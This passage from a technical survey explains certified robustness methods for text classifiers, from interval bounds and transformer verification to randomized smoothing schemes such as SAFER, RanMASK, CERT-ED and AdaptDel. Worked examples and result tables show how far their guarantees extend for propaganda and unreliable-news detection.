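Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* that exact verification, which is both sound and complete, is NP-hard even for a simple network, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the network's size. Most verifiers for text are therefore sound but incomplete. They never certify a vulnerable text, but they fail to certify some robust ones.

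Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and the verifier certifies. Let worst-case accuracy be the share that the classifier gets right for every text in S(x). Worst-case accuracy is usually impossible to measure directly, but a sound verifier and an attack confined to S(x) give limits on either side of it:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

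### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that must contain it. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a weight for each word, subtracts 1, and labels the text non-credible if the result is above 0. It receives the text "Corrupt officials betrayed voters".

| Word | Weight | Permitted substitutes and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| corrupt | 2.0 | crooked 1.6, dishonest 1.1 |
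| officials | 0.2 | bureaucrats 0.5, administrators −0.1 |
| betrayed | 1.5 | deceived 1.2, misled 0.7 |
| voters | 0.1 | electors 0.0 |

The original scores 2.8. The lowest possible score is the sum of the lowest weight for each word, minus 1:

1.1 − 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.0 − 1 = 0.7.

This is still above 0, so all 54 texts in S(x) get the same label. Proving this required looking at 11 weights instead of 54 texts. The bound is exact because one of these texts, "Dishonest administrators misled electors", has this score.

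The bound stops being exact once the classifier has a hidden layer. Suppose that another classifier gives "corrupt" and "betrayed" a value of 2 each and their substitutes "dishonest" and "misled" a value of 1 each, and that no other changes are allowed. Let v be the sum of the two values. The hidden layer uses ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others alone:

h₁ = ReLU(v − 1), h₂ = ReLU(v − 3), score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5.

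| Words used | v | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrupt, betrayed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| corrupt, misled | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| dishonest, betrayed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| dishonest, misled | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All four texts score at least 0.5, so the classifier is robust here. Interval bounds record only that h₁ is between 1 and 3 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The lowest score they allow is 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, which is below 0, so the verifier cannot issue a certificate. No text actually gets this score, because the smallest h₁ requires the mild words, the largest h₂ requires the strong ones, and no text contains both.

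Real classifiers represent words as embeddings, which makes the bounds looser still. If two synonyms have the embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), the ranges also include (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are not the embeddings of any word on the list.

Jia and colleagues removed much of this looseness by changing how they trained the network. They minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper limit that interval bounds give for the worst-case loss, so the network learned parameters that keep the bounds tight. The results below are percentages for film reviews, using a convolutional network, which reads a text through a small sliding window.

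| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random rewordings added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The worst-case accuracy of the last network must lie between 74.2 and 75.0 per cent, so an attacker could gain less than one percentage point by choosing synonyms better. The training method reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 per cent. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. A recurrent network trained in the same way reached a certified accuracy of 63.0 per cent.

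### Adversarial training under a complete check

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied the method to typing errors as well as synonyms. Their attacker may replace up to three characters, each with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. They take all the texts with one error, triple each one's difference from the original, and use the region that these points span, which contains every text with up to three errors. Separate ranges for each character would be far too loose, because they would also allow every character to change at once. Bounding the network's output over the spanned region takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

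Huang and colleagues could check every variant of many of their texts because the texts were short. "You've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants with up to three errors, and replacing "seen" with "sern" changed one classifier's answer. For single sentences from film reviews, they could therefore compare the percentage classified correctly under an attack called HotFlip with the true worst-case percentage.

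| Training | Unaltered texts | Under HotFlip | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| With interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Against typing errors, adversarial training seemed to work slightly better than training with interval bounds until every variant was checked. About half of all the test sentences withstood the HotFlip attack but had a harmful variant that it had missed. This is direct evidence that a defence can look robust only because the attack was weak. The problem was much smaller for synonyms, where the adversarially trained network scored 76.8 per cent under attack and 74.6 per cent in the worst case. A sentence had at most 5,136 synonym variants but up to 1.4 million variants with typing errors, so HotFlip had far fewer variants to search.

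These networks had only a few layers, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) confirms this for BERT, reporting that interval bounds gave no usable result because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### What attention adds

A tighter method keeps track of how each number depends on the input, instead of recording only its range. In the example with a hidden layer, v lies between 2 and 4, and over that range h₂ is never greater than (v − 2)/2. Since h₁ is exactly v − 1, it follows that

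score ≥ (v − 1) − 2 × (v − 2)/2 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The two v terms cancel, so the verifier can issue the certificate that it could not issue using interval bounds. Researchers call this method linear relaxation because it replaces each curved or bent function with straight lines above and below it.

Transformers such as BERT are harder to bound because of attention, which combines information from different words. For each pair of words, the network multiplies a list of numbers computed from one word (the query) by a list computed from the other (the key) and adds up the products. It converts these totals into weights that sum to 1, then uses the weights to average a third set of numbers. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed parameters, but in attention both factors change with the text, and every word can affect the result for every other word.

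Shi and colleagues developed the first verifier for transformers by finding linear bounds for these products. Suppose q lies between q_L and q_U, and k lies between k_L and k_U. Neither q − q_L nor k − k_L can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

qk ≥ k_L × q + q_L × k − q_L × k_L.

The right-hand side is a flat plane that lies below the curved surface qk. A similar argument gives a plane above it:

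qk ≤ k_U × q + q_L × k − q_L × k_U.

The verifier treats the other steps of attention in the same way and combines the bounds until it reaches the output.

Shi and colleagues measured how far the embedding of one word could move in any direction before the verifier could no longer guarantee that the label would stay the same. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that flipped the label. The next table gives averages for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 words.

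| Layers | Radius from interval bounds | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each additional layer made the radius from interval bounds at least 300 times smaller. Linear bounds did far better, but their radius also fell, from 48 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest harmful word. The harmful words were about equally far away in all three networks, so most of this fall probably came from looser bounds rather than more fragile classifiers. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly with the methods available in 2020.

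Later verifiers compute tighter bounds. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes one that uses the requirement that attention weights sum to 1, a constraint that is lost when each weight is bounded separately. The paper's own method aims for exact verification by searching for the smallest change that alters the answer.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the fact that a second plane also lies above the surface qk and touches it along different edges:

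qk ≤ k_L × q + q_U × k − q_U × k_L.

Any weighted average of the two upper planes is also a valid upper bound, so the proof is sound whichever weights are used. Their program, BuFFeT, adjusts the weights for each product with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks, and stops when it can prove that the label stays the same. On transformers with six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large as with the method of Shi and colleagues. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT, it was up to about 2.7 times as large. Networks with one layer showed little or no gain, so the improvement was largest where the older bounds were loosest. All of these tests changed one word at a time.

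### Certifying a region of embedding space

These transformer verifiers certify a region around a word's embedding, not a list of synonyms. As Liu and colleagues argue, such a certificate rules out any synonym attack within the region, but the region may contain no synonyms, because words are isolated points in the embedding space. In the three-layer network, the certified region reached only 7 per cent of the way to the nearest word that flipped the label, and the radius alone doesn't show whether any other word lay inside it. If none did, the original is the only real text the certificate covers.

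Interval bounds on a synonym list avoid this problem because the verifier builds the region to contain all the listed words. The region may also include many points that are not words, which makes the proof harder, but a certificate always covers every text the list allows.

A tester can also embed several paraphrases of a text and use the verifier to try to certify a region that encloses them all. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares such regions with a small ball around a single text, though it certifies the behavior of individual parts of the attention mechanism rather than the final label. In BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, two of these parts had identical results over the ball but different results over regions built from sets of five paraphrases, so the shape of the region can affect what a verifier finds.

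A region built from five paraphrases of a claim may leave out the one that a propagandist writes. A larger region would include more paraphrases, but also more sentences that mean something else. Chiang and Lee found that sentence embeddings barely distinguish antonyms from synonyms, so a region large enough to include most faithful rewordings might also contain the claim's negation, for which a fact-checking classifier should give a different answer.

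### Certificates for character edits

Interval bounds require a text of fixed length, so they cannot easily handle insertions and deletions. Inserting a letter, for example, shifts every later letter by one place. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids this problem by bounding how much a single edit can change the classifier's output.

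Let g(x) be the margin, meaning the score of the predicted label minus the score of its closest rival. Let d(x, x′) be the edit distance in characters. A Lipschitz constant is a number G for which

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × d(x, x′)

for all texts x′. The label cannot change while G × d is smaller than g(x). If the margin is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6, but three could reverse the label, so the certified radius is 2.

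LipsLev finds a constant for each layer and multiplies these constants. The layers after the input produce lists of numbers, not characters, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a version of edit distance in which inserting, deleting or changing a list adds an amount that depends on the size of the numbers involved. During training, they divide each layer's output by its constant, which keeps G at or below 1. Calculating the certified radius then requires only one run of the classifier.

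They tested LipsLev on AG-News, a set of news texts sorted by topic, using a convolutional network that classified 74.80 per cent of unaltered texts correctly. The table compares LipsLev's certified accuracy with the accuracy certified by interval bounds, which they adapted to allow insertions and deletions, and by checking every variant.

| Method | 1 edit | 2 edits | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
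| Checking every variant | 62.07% | took too long | 29.12 |
| Interval bounds | 29.10% | not possible | 31.54 |
| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.0097 |

LipsLev is about 3,000 times faster than the alternatives here, but it fails to certify more than a third of the texts that are robust to one edit. For two edits, the proven lower bound on accuracy is 13.93 per cent and the strongest attack left accuracy at 46.47 per cent, so the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between the two. Two edits also allow very little rewording, since changing "Despite" to "Given" takes six.

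Keeping G small makes the classifier less accurate. On sentences from film reviews, one version of the network reached 87.2 per cent accuracy with ordinary training, but LipsLev could certify none of the texts. With the limit on G, accuracy fell to 66.6 per cent and certified accuracy was 7.2 per cent. The main experiments used a single convolutional layer, and adding more layers lowered both accuracy and certified accuracy.

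LipsLev does not cover transformers. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because there is no limit to how sharply its output can respond to a change in its input. Most transformers also first group characters into tokens, and a single typo can change how they split a word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that extending the method would require a way to bound the effect of this grouping.

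### Bounding slope and curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train small networks to respond smoothly to changes in word embeddings. Let F be one of the network's outputs and δ the change in its input. M limits the slope of F in each direction, and T limits its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Their central result is that

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

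The training loss is the ordinary loss plus penalties for large values of M and T. Growth bound matrices, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, penalised only M.

The curvature term cannot make this bound tighter, although Bouri and colleagues describe the result as a tighter certificate. M already limits the slope everywhere in the permitted region, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and the second sum can only add to it. Penalising curvature may still help the network learn, but that would have to be tested experimentally.

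Bouri and colleagues tested a convolutional network and a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions. They report no certified accuracy for any network. Their headline "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7 per cent is the convolutional network's accuracy under a particle swarm attack on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted into ten topics. That figure is 23.4 points higher than with growth bound matrices. For the BiLSTM, they calculate the curvature limit only for the last step in each direction, so it does not cover how an earlier word's effect builds up through the steps in between.

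The 90.7 per cent figure also counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered texts correctly, compared with 72.8 per cent for growth bound matrices. Its robust accuracy over all texts is therefore about 57 per cent (0.633 × 0.907).

The comparison with other methods may therefore be unfair. Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack the same way for every method, but some of their figures for the other methods look like accuracies over all texts. They report about 76 per cent for a convolutional network trained with interval bounds on film reviews, which is close to the 75.0 per cent that Jia and colleagues measured over all texts. If the figure of 67.3 per cent for growth bound matrices on Yahoo! Answers also covers all texts, the older method was about ten points better. Reporting both methods' accuracy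 over the same set of texts would settle this.

### How large a classifier can be

The strongest certificates covering whole lists of synonyms are for convolutional and recurrent networks with a few layers. Of the four classifiers in BODEGA, only the BiLSTM is a type of network that interval bounds have certified at a useful rate, and it would need retraining with those bounds. LipsLev works best with a single convolutional layer.

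BuFFeT computes bounds for transformers with up to six layers, but only for a small region around one word. The version of BERT in BODEGA has twelve layers, and the two Gemma models are larger. So bounding the computation does not yet give useful certificates for the models that developers would normally choose for credibility assessment. Randomized smoothing, which classifies a text by majority vote over many randomly altered copies, avoids this limit because its proof does not depend on what happens inside the network.

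## What can be proved by voting over randomly altered copies?

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, around an existing one, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a text, alters each at random (for example, by removing some words), runs the base classifier on every copy and returns the label that most copies get. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so a platform that wants the guarantee has to label texts by this vote.

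Let h be the base classifier and φ(x) a randomly altered copy of the text x. The vote share of a label c is

v_c(x) = the probability that h(φ(x)) = c,

and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share.

The proof works because similar texts produce many of the same copies. For example, one propaganda sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left", and an altered version replaces "Despite" with "Given". If the program deletes each word with a probability of 90 per cent, it removes the first word from nine copies in ten, and those copies are the same for both sentences. At most one vote in ten can therefore differ between them. If "propaganda" gets 95 per cent of the votes for the original, it gets at least 85 per cent for the altered version and still wins. The proof does not depend on the base classifier, so it applies to Gemma 7B as well as to a small recurrent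 network.

The program usually cannot compute the exact vote share, since there are about 8.4 million ways to delete words from a sentence of 23 words. It draws a sample of copies and calculates a cautious lower limit on the true share, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method. This method finds the lowest true share compatible with the sample at a chosen level of confidence. If 4,000 copies out of 4,000 get the same label, the true share is at least 99.93 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Each such certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, typically at most 5 per cent.

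### Swapping in synonyms

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, used randomized smoothing against the synonym attacks that Jia and colleagues had studied with interval bounds. In each copy, SAFER replaces every word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. Two synonyms have overlapping sets, so they often turn into the same word. Let q be the share of a word's set that also belongs to the set of its synonym, taking the synonym with the least overlap. If the attacker may replace R words, no label's vote share can change by more than

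1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R,

where the product covers the R words with the smallest overlaps. With three words and an overlap of 0.9 for each, the limit is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271. The leading label could lose that much and the runner-up could gain it, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 0.542. Ye and colleagues proved that nobody can improve on this limit knowing only the two vote shares.

On film reviews in which the attacker could replace every word, SAFER had a certified accuracy of 87.35 per cent with BERT, a network too deep for interval bounds. It reached 81.16 per cent with a convolutional network, compared with 79.74 per cent for the interval method of Jia and colleagues.

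SAFER succeeds partly because of how it builds its sets. It groups words with their synonyms, the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on. If a group has no more than 100 words, all its members share the same set, so q is 1 and swapping them cannot affect the vote. This is close to giving all synonyms the same embedding, which Jia and colleagues rejected because it would merge "good" with "terrible". Limiting the size of the sets reduces this problem. When Ye and colleagues raised the limit from 100 to 1,000 words, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88 to 68 per cent. When they lowered it to 20, certified accuracy fell from 81 to 66 per cent, because the sets of two synonyms overlapped less.

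### Hiding words

SAFER's certificate holds only if the attacker uses the defender's list of synonyms. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this assumption unrealistic, since BERT-ATTACK generates its substitutes during the attack and DeepWordBug misspells words. Their method, RanMASK, replaces a fixed share of the words in each copy with a blank marker. If the marker replaces a word the attacker changed, that change cannot affect the prediction for that copy, whatever the attacker wrote.

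Suppose a text has n words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker has replaced d. The probability that a copy shows at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a text of 40 words with 36 hidden, replacing five words gives Δ = 0.43. A label with a vote share above 0.93 would then keep its majority whatever the five new words are. With seven replacements Δ is 0.55, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

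Zeng and colleagues tighten this bound. Some of the copies that show a replaced word did not vote for the winning label in the first place, so those votes cannot be lost. They therefore multiply Δ by β, the share of such copies that voted for the winner when the text was unaltered. The certificate requires

v_c(x) − β × Δ > 0.5.

This is correct if β is known for the words that the attacker replaces. Zeng and colleagues instead estimate β by the overall vote share, because the two were almost equal when averaged over randomly chosen words. But an attacker doesn't choose words at random, so this shortcut can certify a text that is not robust. For example, hiding eight words of a ten-word text gives 45 possible copies. Suppose that all nine copies showing one key word are labelled propaganda, along with 20 of the other 36. The vote share is 29/45, or 0.644, and Δ for one replacement is 0.2.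 The shortcut gives 0.644 − 0.644 × 0.2 = 0.516, which is above one half, so it certifies the text against one replacement. But replacing the key word could change all nine of its votes, leaving propaganda with 20 of 45 and reversing the verdict.

RanMASK's published figures all use this shortcut, so they are estimates rather than strict proofs. When RanMASK hid 90 per cent of each AG-News text, at least half the texts had a radius of five words or more. For single sentences from film reviews, the best comparable figure was two words. With 90 per cent of the words hidden, the classifier could not learn from these sentences at all, and its accuracy was 49.6 per cent. Voting over fragments requires evidence that is spread throughout the text, but one or two words often decide whether a review is favourable, and most copies no longer contain them.

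*RobustMask* (2025) extends the idea to search, which fact-checking systems depend on. It hides random words in documents to certify the models that rank search results.

### Why one inserted word defeats these certificates

SAFER and RanMASK measure change by Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ. This works for substitutions, but a single insertion shifts every later word. Adding "Allegedly" to the front of "Corrupt officials betrayed voters" changes all four original positions and creates a fifth, although the edit distance in words is 1.

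A larger radius does not solve this problem. A masked copy keeps a marker for each hidden word, so it always has as many places as the original text has words. A four-word text and a five-word text therefore have no copies in common, and the proof depends on shared copies. An attacker can escape a substitution-only certificate by inserting one word, as BAE and CLARE both do.

### Deleting words

CERT-ED, published by Huang and colleagues in 2024, solves this problem by deleting words and closing the gaps. A copy of the longer text that is missing "Allegedly" could also have come from the shorter text. The program deletes each word independently with probability p, the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues trained the base classifier, a RoBERTa model, on texts shortened in the same way. They adapted the method from their earlier work on malware detection, which allowed only two labels.

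Suppose an attacker makes x′ by replacing r words of x, and the program deletes the same positions from both texts. With probability p^r it deletes all r replaced words, and the two copies are then identical and get the same label. The labels can differ only in the remaining cases, which have a total probability of 1 − p^r. If μ is the leading label's vote share for x and μ′ is the runner-up's, then for x′

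leading label's share ≥ μ − (1 − p^r)

runner-up's share ≤ μ′ + (1 − p^r).

The leading label stays ahead if μ − μ′ > 2(1 − p^r), which is the same as

p^r > (2 + μ′ − μ) / 2.

Because p is less than 1, p^r shrinks as r grows. Ignoring exact ties, the largest r that satisfies the condition is

r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ′ − μ) / 2)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In practice, the program uses the cautious limits from the sample in place of μ and μ′.

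For example, if p is 0.9, μ is 0.95 and μ′ is 0.05, the fraction is 0.55 and log₀.₉(0.55) is 5.67, so the certified radius is 5. Five edits can change up to 41 per cent of the votes, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59. The leading label then keeps at least 54 per cent and the runner-up gets at most 46 per cent. Six edits could change up to 47 per cent, which would be enough to reverse the result.

The theorem by Huang and colleagues extends this radius to any mixture of word insertions, deletions and substitutions. The radius for substitutions also holds for the other edits because a substitution is the attacker's most effective edit, since it both removes an original word and adds a new one. With the same vote shares, the theorem's bounds would allow six edits if the attacker could only add words and 21 if the attacker could only remove them. Removing words is the weakest attack because the base classifier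 has already voted on copies with most of the words missing.

A certificate guarantees only a minimum level of robustness, so it does not predict which classifier will do best against a particular attack. When Huang and colleagues attacked AG-News classifiers with TextFooler, accuracy was 22.1 per cent for an undefended model, 48.5 per cent for RanMASK and 56.1 per cent for CERT-ED. Under CLARE, which can insert words, RanMASK did better than CERT-ED (77.3 against 67.9 per cent), although only CERT-ED has a certificate for insertions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the ten-minute limit on each attack. CERT-ED answers queries faster, so CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries per text against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK.

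### The ceiling on the radius

This theorem cannot give a large radius even for a perfect base classifier. If the vote is unanimous, μ is 1 and μ′ is 0, and the radius is ⌊log_p(1/2)⌋. This maximum depends only on the deletion rate. Raising the rate increases the maximum but leaves less text to classify, as the table shows for a sentence of 23 words and a news article of 709, the average length in BODEGA.

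| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Words left of 23, on average | Copies of the sentence with no words left | Words left of 709, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 4.6 | 0.6% | 142 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 2.3 | 8.9% | 71 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 1.2 | 30.7% | 35 |

A person could often recognise propaganda from 35 scattered words of an article, but seldom from one or two words of a sentence. The empty copies also lower the ceiling for short texts. They are identical, so the base classifier has to give them all the same label. If that label is "credible", a 23-word propaganda sentence can get at most 69 per cent of the votes at a deletion rate of 0.95, which limits its radius to 4, although the general ceiling is 13. At a rate of 0.9, the same sentence could have a radius of 5, so the higher rate gives less protection.

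The AG-News results fit this explanation. The texts average about 38 words. Half of them had a radius of three or more at a deletion rate of 0.9, and raising the rate to 0.95 brought no improvement. At 0.99, about two thirds of the copies of a typical text are empty, and accuracy fell to 25 per cent, the same as guessing among the four topics.

A radius of five or six words covers most attacks that replace a word or two, such as changing "Despite" to "Given". TREPAT's faithful paraphrase of the sentence about food prices is six word edits from the original, just within the ceiling at a rate of 0.9. BERT-ATTACK changed about ten words on average in long articles, so a radius of six may not be enough for them.

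For fact checking, even a small certified radius can be undesirable. If a classifier has a certified radius of 1 for a claim, its verdict must stay the same after someone inserts "not", so it is wrong about one of the two versions. High certified accuracy in this task could therefore mean that the classifier is not sensitive enough to individual words.

### Adjusting the deletion rate to the text

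With a single deletion rate for all texts, a rate that suits a long article leaves almost nothing of a short post. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate increase with the length of the text:

p(x) = max(p_min, 1 − k / |x|).

Here |x| is the number of words, p_min is the lowest permitted rate, and k controls how many words remain. They chose k so that a text of average length gets the rate p_min. If the average is 230 words and p_min is 0.9, then k is 23. A text of 460 words gets a rate of 0.95, and one of 920 words gets 0.975. Copies of all three texts keep 23 words on average.

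Long texts gain most because the ceiling on the radius rises while the base classifier still receives about the same number of words. In this example, the ceiling is about 6 for 230 words, 13 for 460 and 27 for 920. For long texts it is roughly 0.69 × |x| / k, so it grows in proportion to length. A text shorter than average keeps the rate p_min and gains nothing. The method sets this minimum because a lower rate could leave short texts with a radius of zero.

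The changing rate makes the proof harder. Adding a word to a text of 460 words raises its deletion rate from 0.95 to about 0.9501. The original and the edited text can still produce the same copy, but the probabilities differ from those used in the fixed-rate proof. The new proof allows for the worst case, in which the winning votes come from the copies that lose the most probability. Finding this case is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items that reach a required weight at the lowest total value. The program checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r edits, and increases r until a combination fails.

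A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. Across four datasets, the two versions raised the average certified radius by more than 50 per cent compared with RanMASK and CERT-ED, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by no more than 2 per cent. On Yelp reviews, the results were mixed for the shorter half of the texts, and the gains were largest for the longest quarter.

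The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate increased by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of a few hundred words, an attacker can make each edit at any position and use any of about 50,000 words, so one more edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more. Thirty orders of magnitude therefore correspond to only about four or five extra edits, and nearly all the additional texts are nonsense.

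### The dispute over Text-CRS

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), published the year before CERT-ED, already offered certificates for text classifiers that cover substituting, reordering, inserting and deleting words. It treats a text as a table with a fixed number of rows, n, each holding the embedding of one word. Every edit is then a combination of moving rows and changing their contents. Deleting a word, for instance, blanks its row and moves the blank row to the end.

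Text-CRS uses a different kind of random alteration for each operation. For substitutions it picks close synonyms more often than distant ones, whereas SAFER picks all the words in a set equally often. For deletions it shuffles the rows and blanks some of them. For insertions it shuffles the rows and adds random numbers to the embeddings. The certificates for insertion and deletion each cover only edits that stay within two limits, one on the total distance that rows move and one on the change in their contents.

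Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracies of up to 93.6 per cent for insertions and 94.6 per cent for deletions with BERT on AG-News. These figures do not show how many words an attacker may insert or delete. Huang and colleagues tried to convert the two limits into a number of words and concluded that it was zero for any text longer than two words.

In their argument for deletion, the text fills all n rows. Deleting the first word then moves each of the other n − 1 words by one place and the blank by n − 1 places, for a total of 2(n − 1). The limit on movement is n times the lead in vote share, so it cannot exceed n. But 2(n − 1) exceeds n whenever n is more than 2. For a text of 40 words, the deletion requires a limit of 78, and the certificate allows at most 40. Huang and colleagues therefore call the resulting edit-distance certificate vacuous and left Text-CRS out of their experiments.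 *AdaptDel* repeats the criticism.

The criticism is right if the published certificate is taken as a guarantee against edits anywhere in a text. The certificate covers some deletions, since removing the 35th of 40 words moves the rows by only 10 places in total, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can choose which word to delete.

For deletions, however, the problem may be in the proof rather than the method. Text-CRS shuffles the whole text when it certifies deletions, and after a complete random shuffle the original word order has no effect on the vote. A proof that used this fact would not need a limit on movement, but it would still have to show how many words can be blanked without changing the result of the vote. Insertions have a second problem because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the reported limit on changes in content is smaller than the distance between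 the two most dissimilar word embeddings, so the certificate cannot cover inserting an arbitrary word.

### Extending the vote to large language models

Smoothing usually requires training the base classifier on altered copies, because a model trained on whole texts may handle fragments badly. A developer who can only send queries to a company's model cannot retrain it. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to make the copies read like normal text.

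CluCERT first uses a language model to rank the words by importance and keeps only the most important ones. It then hides a random share of these and fills the gaps with synonyms, taken mainly from WordNet. Next, it groups the copies by the similarity of their embeddings and keeps only the largest group, on the assumption that the others have drifted from the original meaning. The language model labels the remaining copies, and CluCERT calculates a radius with a formula like RanMASK's.

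With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base classifier, CluCERT's average radius was 3.51 words on AG-News and 1.58 on film-review sentences, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for RanMASK. Without the grouping step, CluCERT's averages were 3.38 and 1.51, so most of its advantage over RanMASK came from the other changes.

These radii cover only substitutions, so inserting even one word puts a text outside the guarantee. They also apply to the shortened text, not to the original that the attacker edits. Changing one word of the original could lead the language model to rank the words differently and keep several different ones, so one edit could change many words in the shortened text.

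CluCERT has a more basic problem in how it makes and selects its copies. The proof assumes that the copies of the two texts are identical once the attacker's words are hidden. But CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so the attacker's word can still affect the copy. The grouping step also depends on the text, and discarding dissenting copies can increase the leading label's share without giving the two texts any more copies in common. Wang and colleagues prove that a larger lead gives a larger radius, but they apply a bound derived for all the copies to a vote that counts only some of them. They also adopt RanMASK's shortcut for β. CluCERT's figures are therefore best read as estimates of how stable a language model's answers are. A strict certificate would require counting every vote and filling the gaps without using the hidden words.

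## How much do the guarantees cover for unreliable news?

Most published certificates for text are for programs that classify film reviews or news topics, and few people have a reason to attack a program that sorts news by topic. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested CERT-ED, which classifies copies of a text with words randomly deleted and takes a vote, on two datasets of unreliable news. The unreliable articles in LUN are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, and SatNews comes from research on detecting satire. On both datasets, the guarantee for a typical article covers changes to about 2 per cent of its words.

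### Certified radii on two news datasets

The table shows how accuracy and the certified radius, in words, depend on the deletion rate. The last column gives the ceiling, the radius a unanimous vote would produce.

| Dataset | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | no deletion | 99.16% | – | – |
| LUN | 0.90 | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 0.95 | 96.11% | 10 | 13 |
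| LUN | 0.99 | 86.89% | 19 | 68 |
| SatNews | no deletion | 94.22% | – | – |
| SatNews | 0.90 | 93.18% | 5 | 6 |
| SatNews | 0.95 | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |
| SatNews | 0.99 | 85.81% | 16 | 68 |

LUN articles average 270 words and SatNews articles 385. Huang and colleagues' main results are a median radius of 6 words for LUN and 8 for SatNews, or 2.2 and 2.1 per cent of an average article. At least half the articles have a radius that large, but the rest may have a much smaller one.

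On LUN, at a deletion rate of 0.9, the median radius is already at its ceiling, so a better base classifier could not increase it. A higher deletion rate can, but it leaves fewer words for the classifier. At 0.99, the median radius is 19, or 7 per cent of the article, but a copy of an average article keeps fewer than three words, and the classifier gets about one article in eight wrong.

Deletion can reduce accuracy, but on SatNews a deletion rate of 0.8 raised it from 94.22 to 95.60 per cent. Training on fragments may have stopped the model from relying on accidental details, though nobody has tested that explanation.

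AdaptDel, a later method that deletes more words from longer texts, gives larger radii on LUN than CERT-ED does. Huang and colleagues report mean radii, which can't be compared with the medians above. CERT-ED at a rate of 0.9 had a mean radius of 4.94 and an accuracy of 98.20 per cent, while AdaptDel had a mean radius of 5.65 and an accuracy of 97.88 per cent. AdaptDel+, which searches for the best number of words to keep, had a mean radius of 10.69 and an accuracy of 95.09 per cent. It did worse than expected on the shortest quarter of LUN articles, which they attribute to instability in its search.

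### Counting the texts that a certificate covers

A radius of 6 does not cover the same texts for every method. RanMASK, the method that hides words, certifies only substitutions, while CERT-ED also certifies insertions and deletions. To compare them, Huang and colleagues count the texts inside each certificate and call the result the certified cardinality. For a text of n words, a vocabulary of V words and a radius of r substitutions, it is

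1 + Σ C(n, i) × (V − 1)^i, summed over i from 1 to r.

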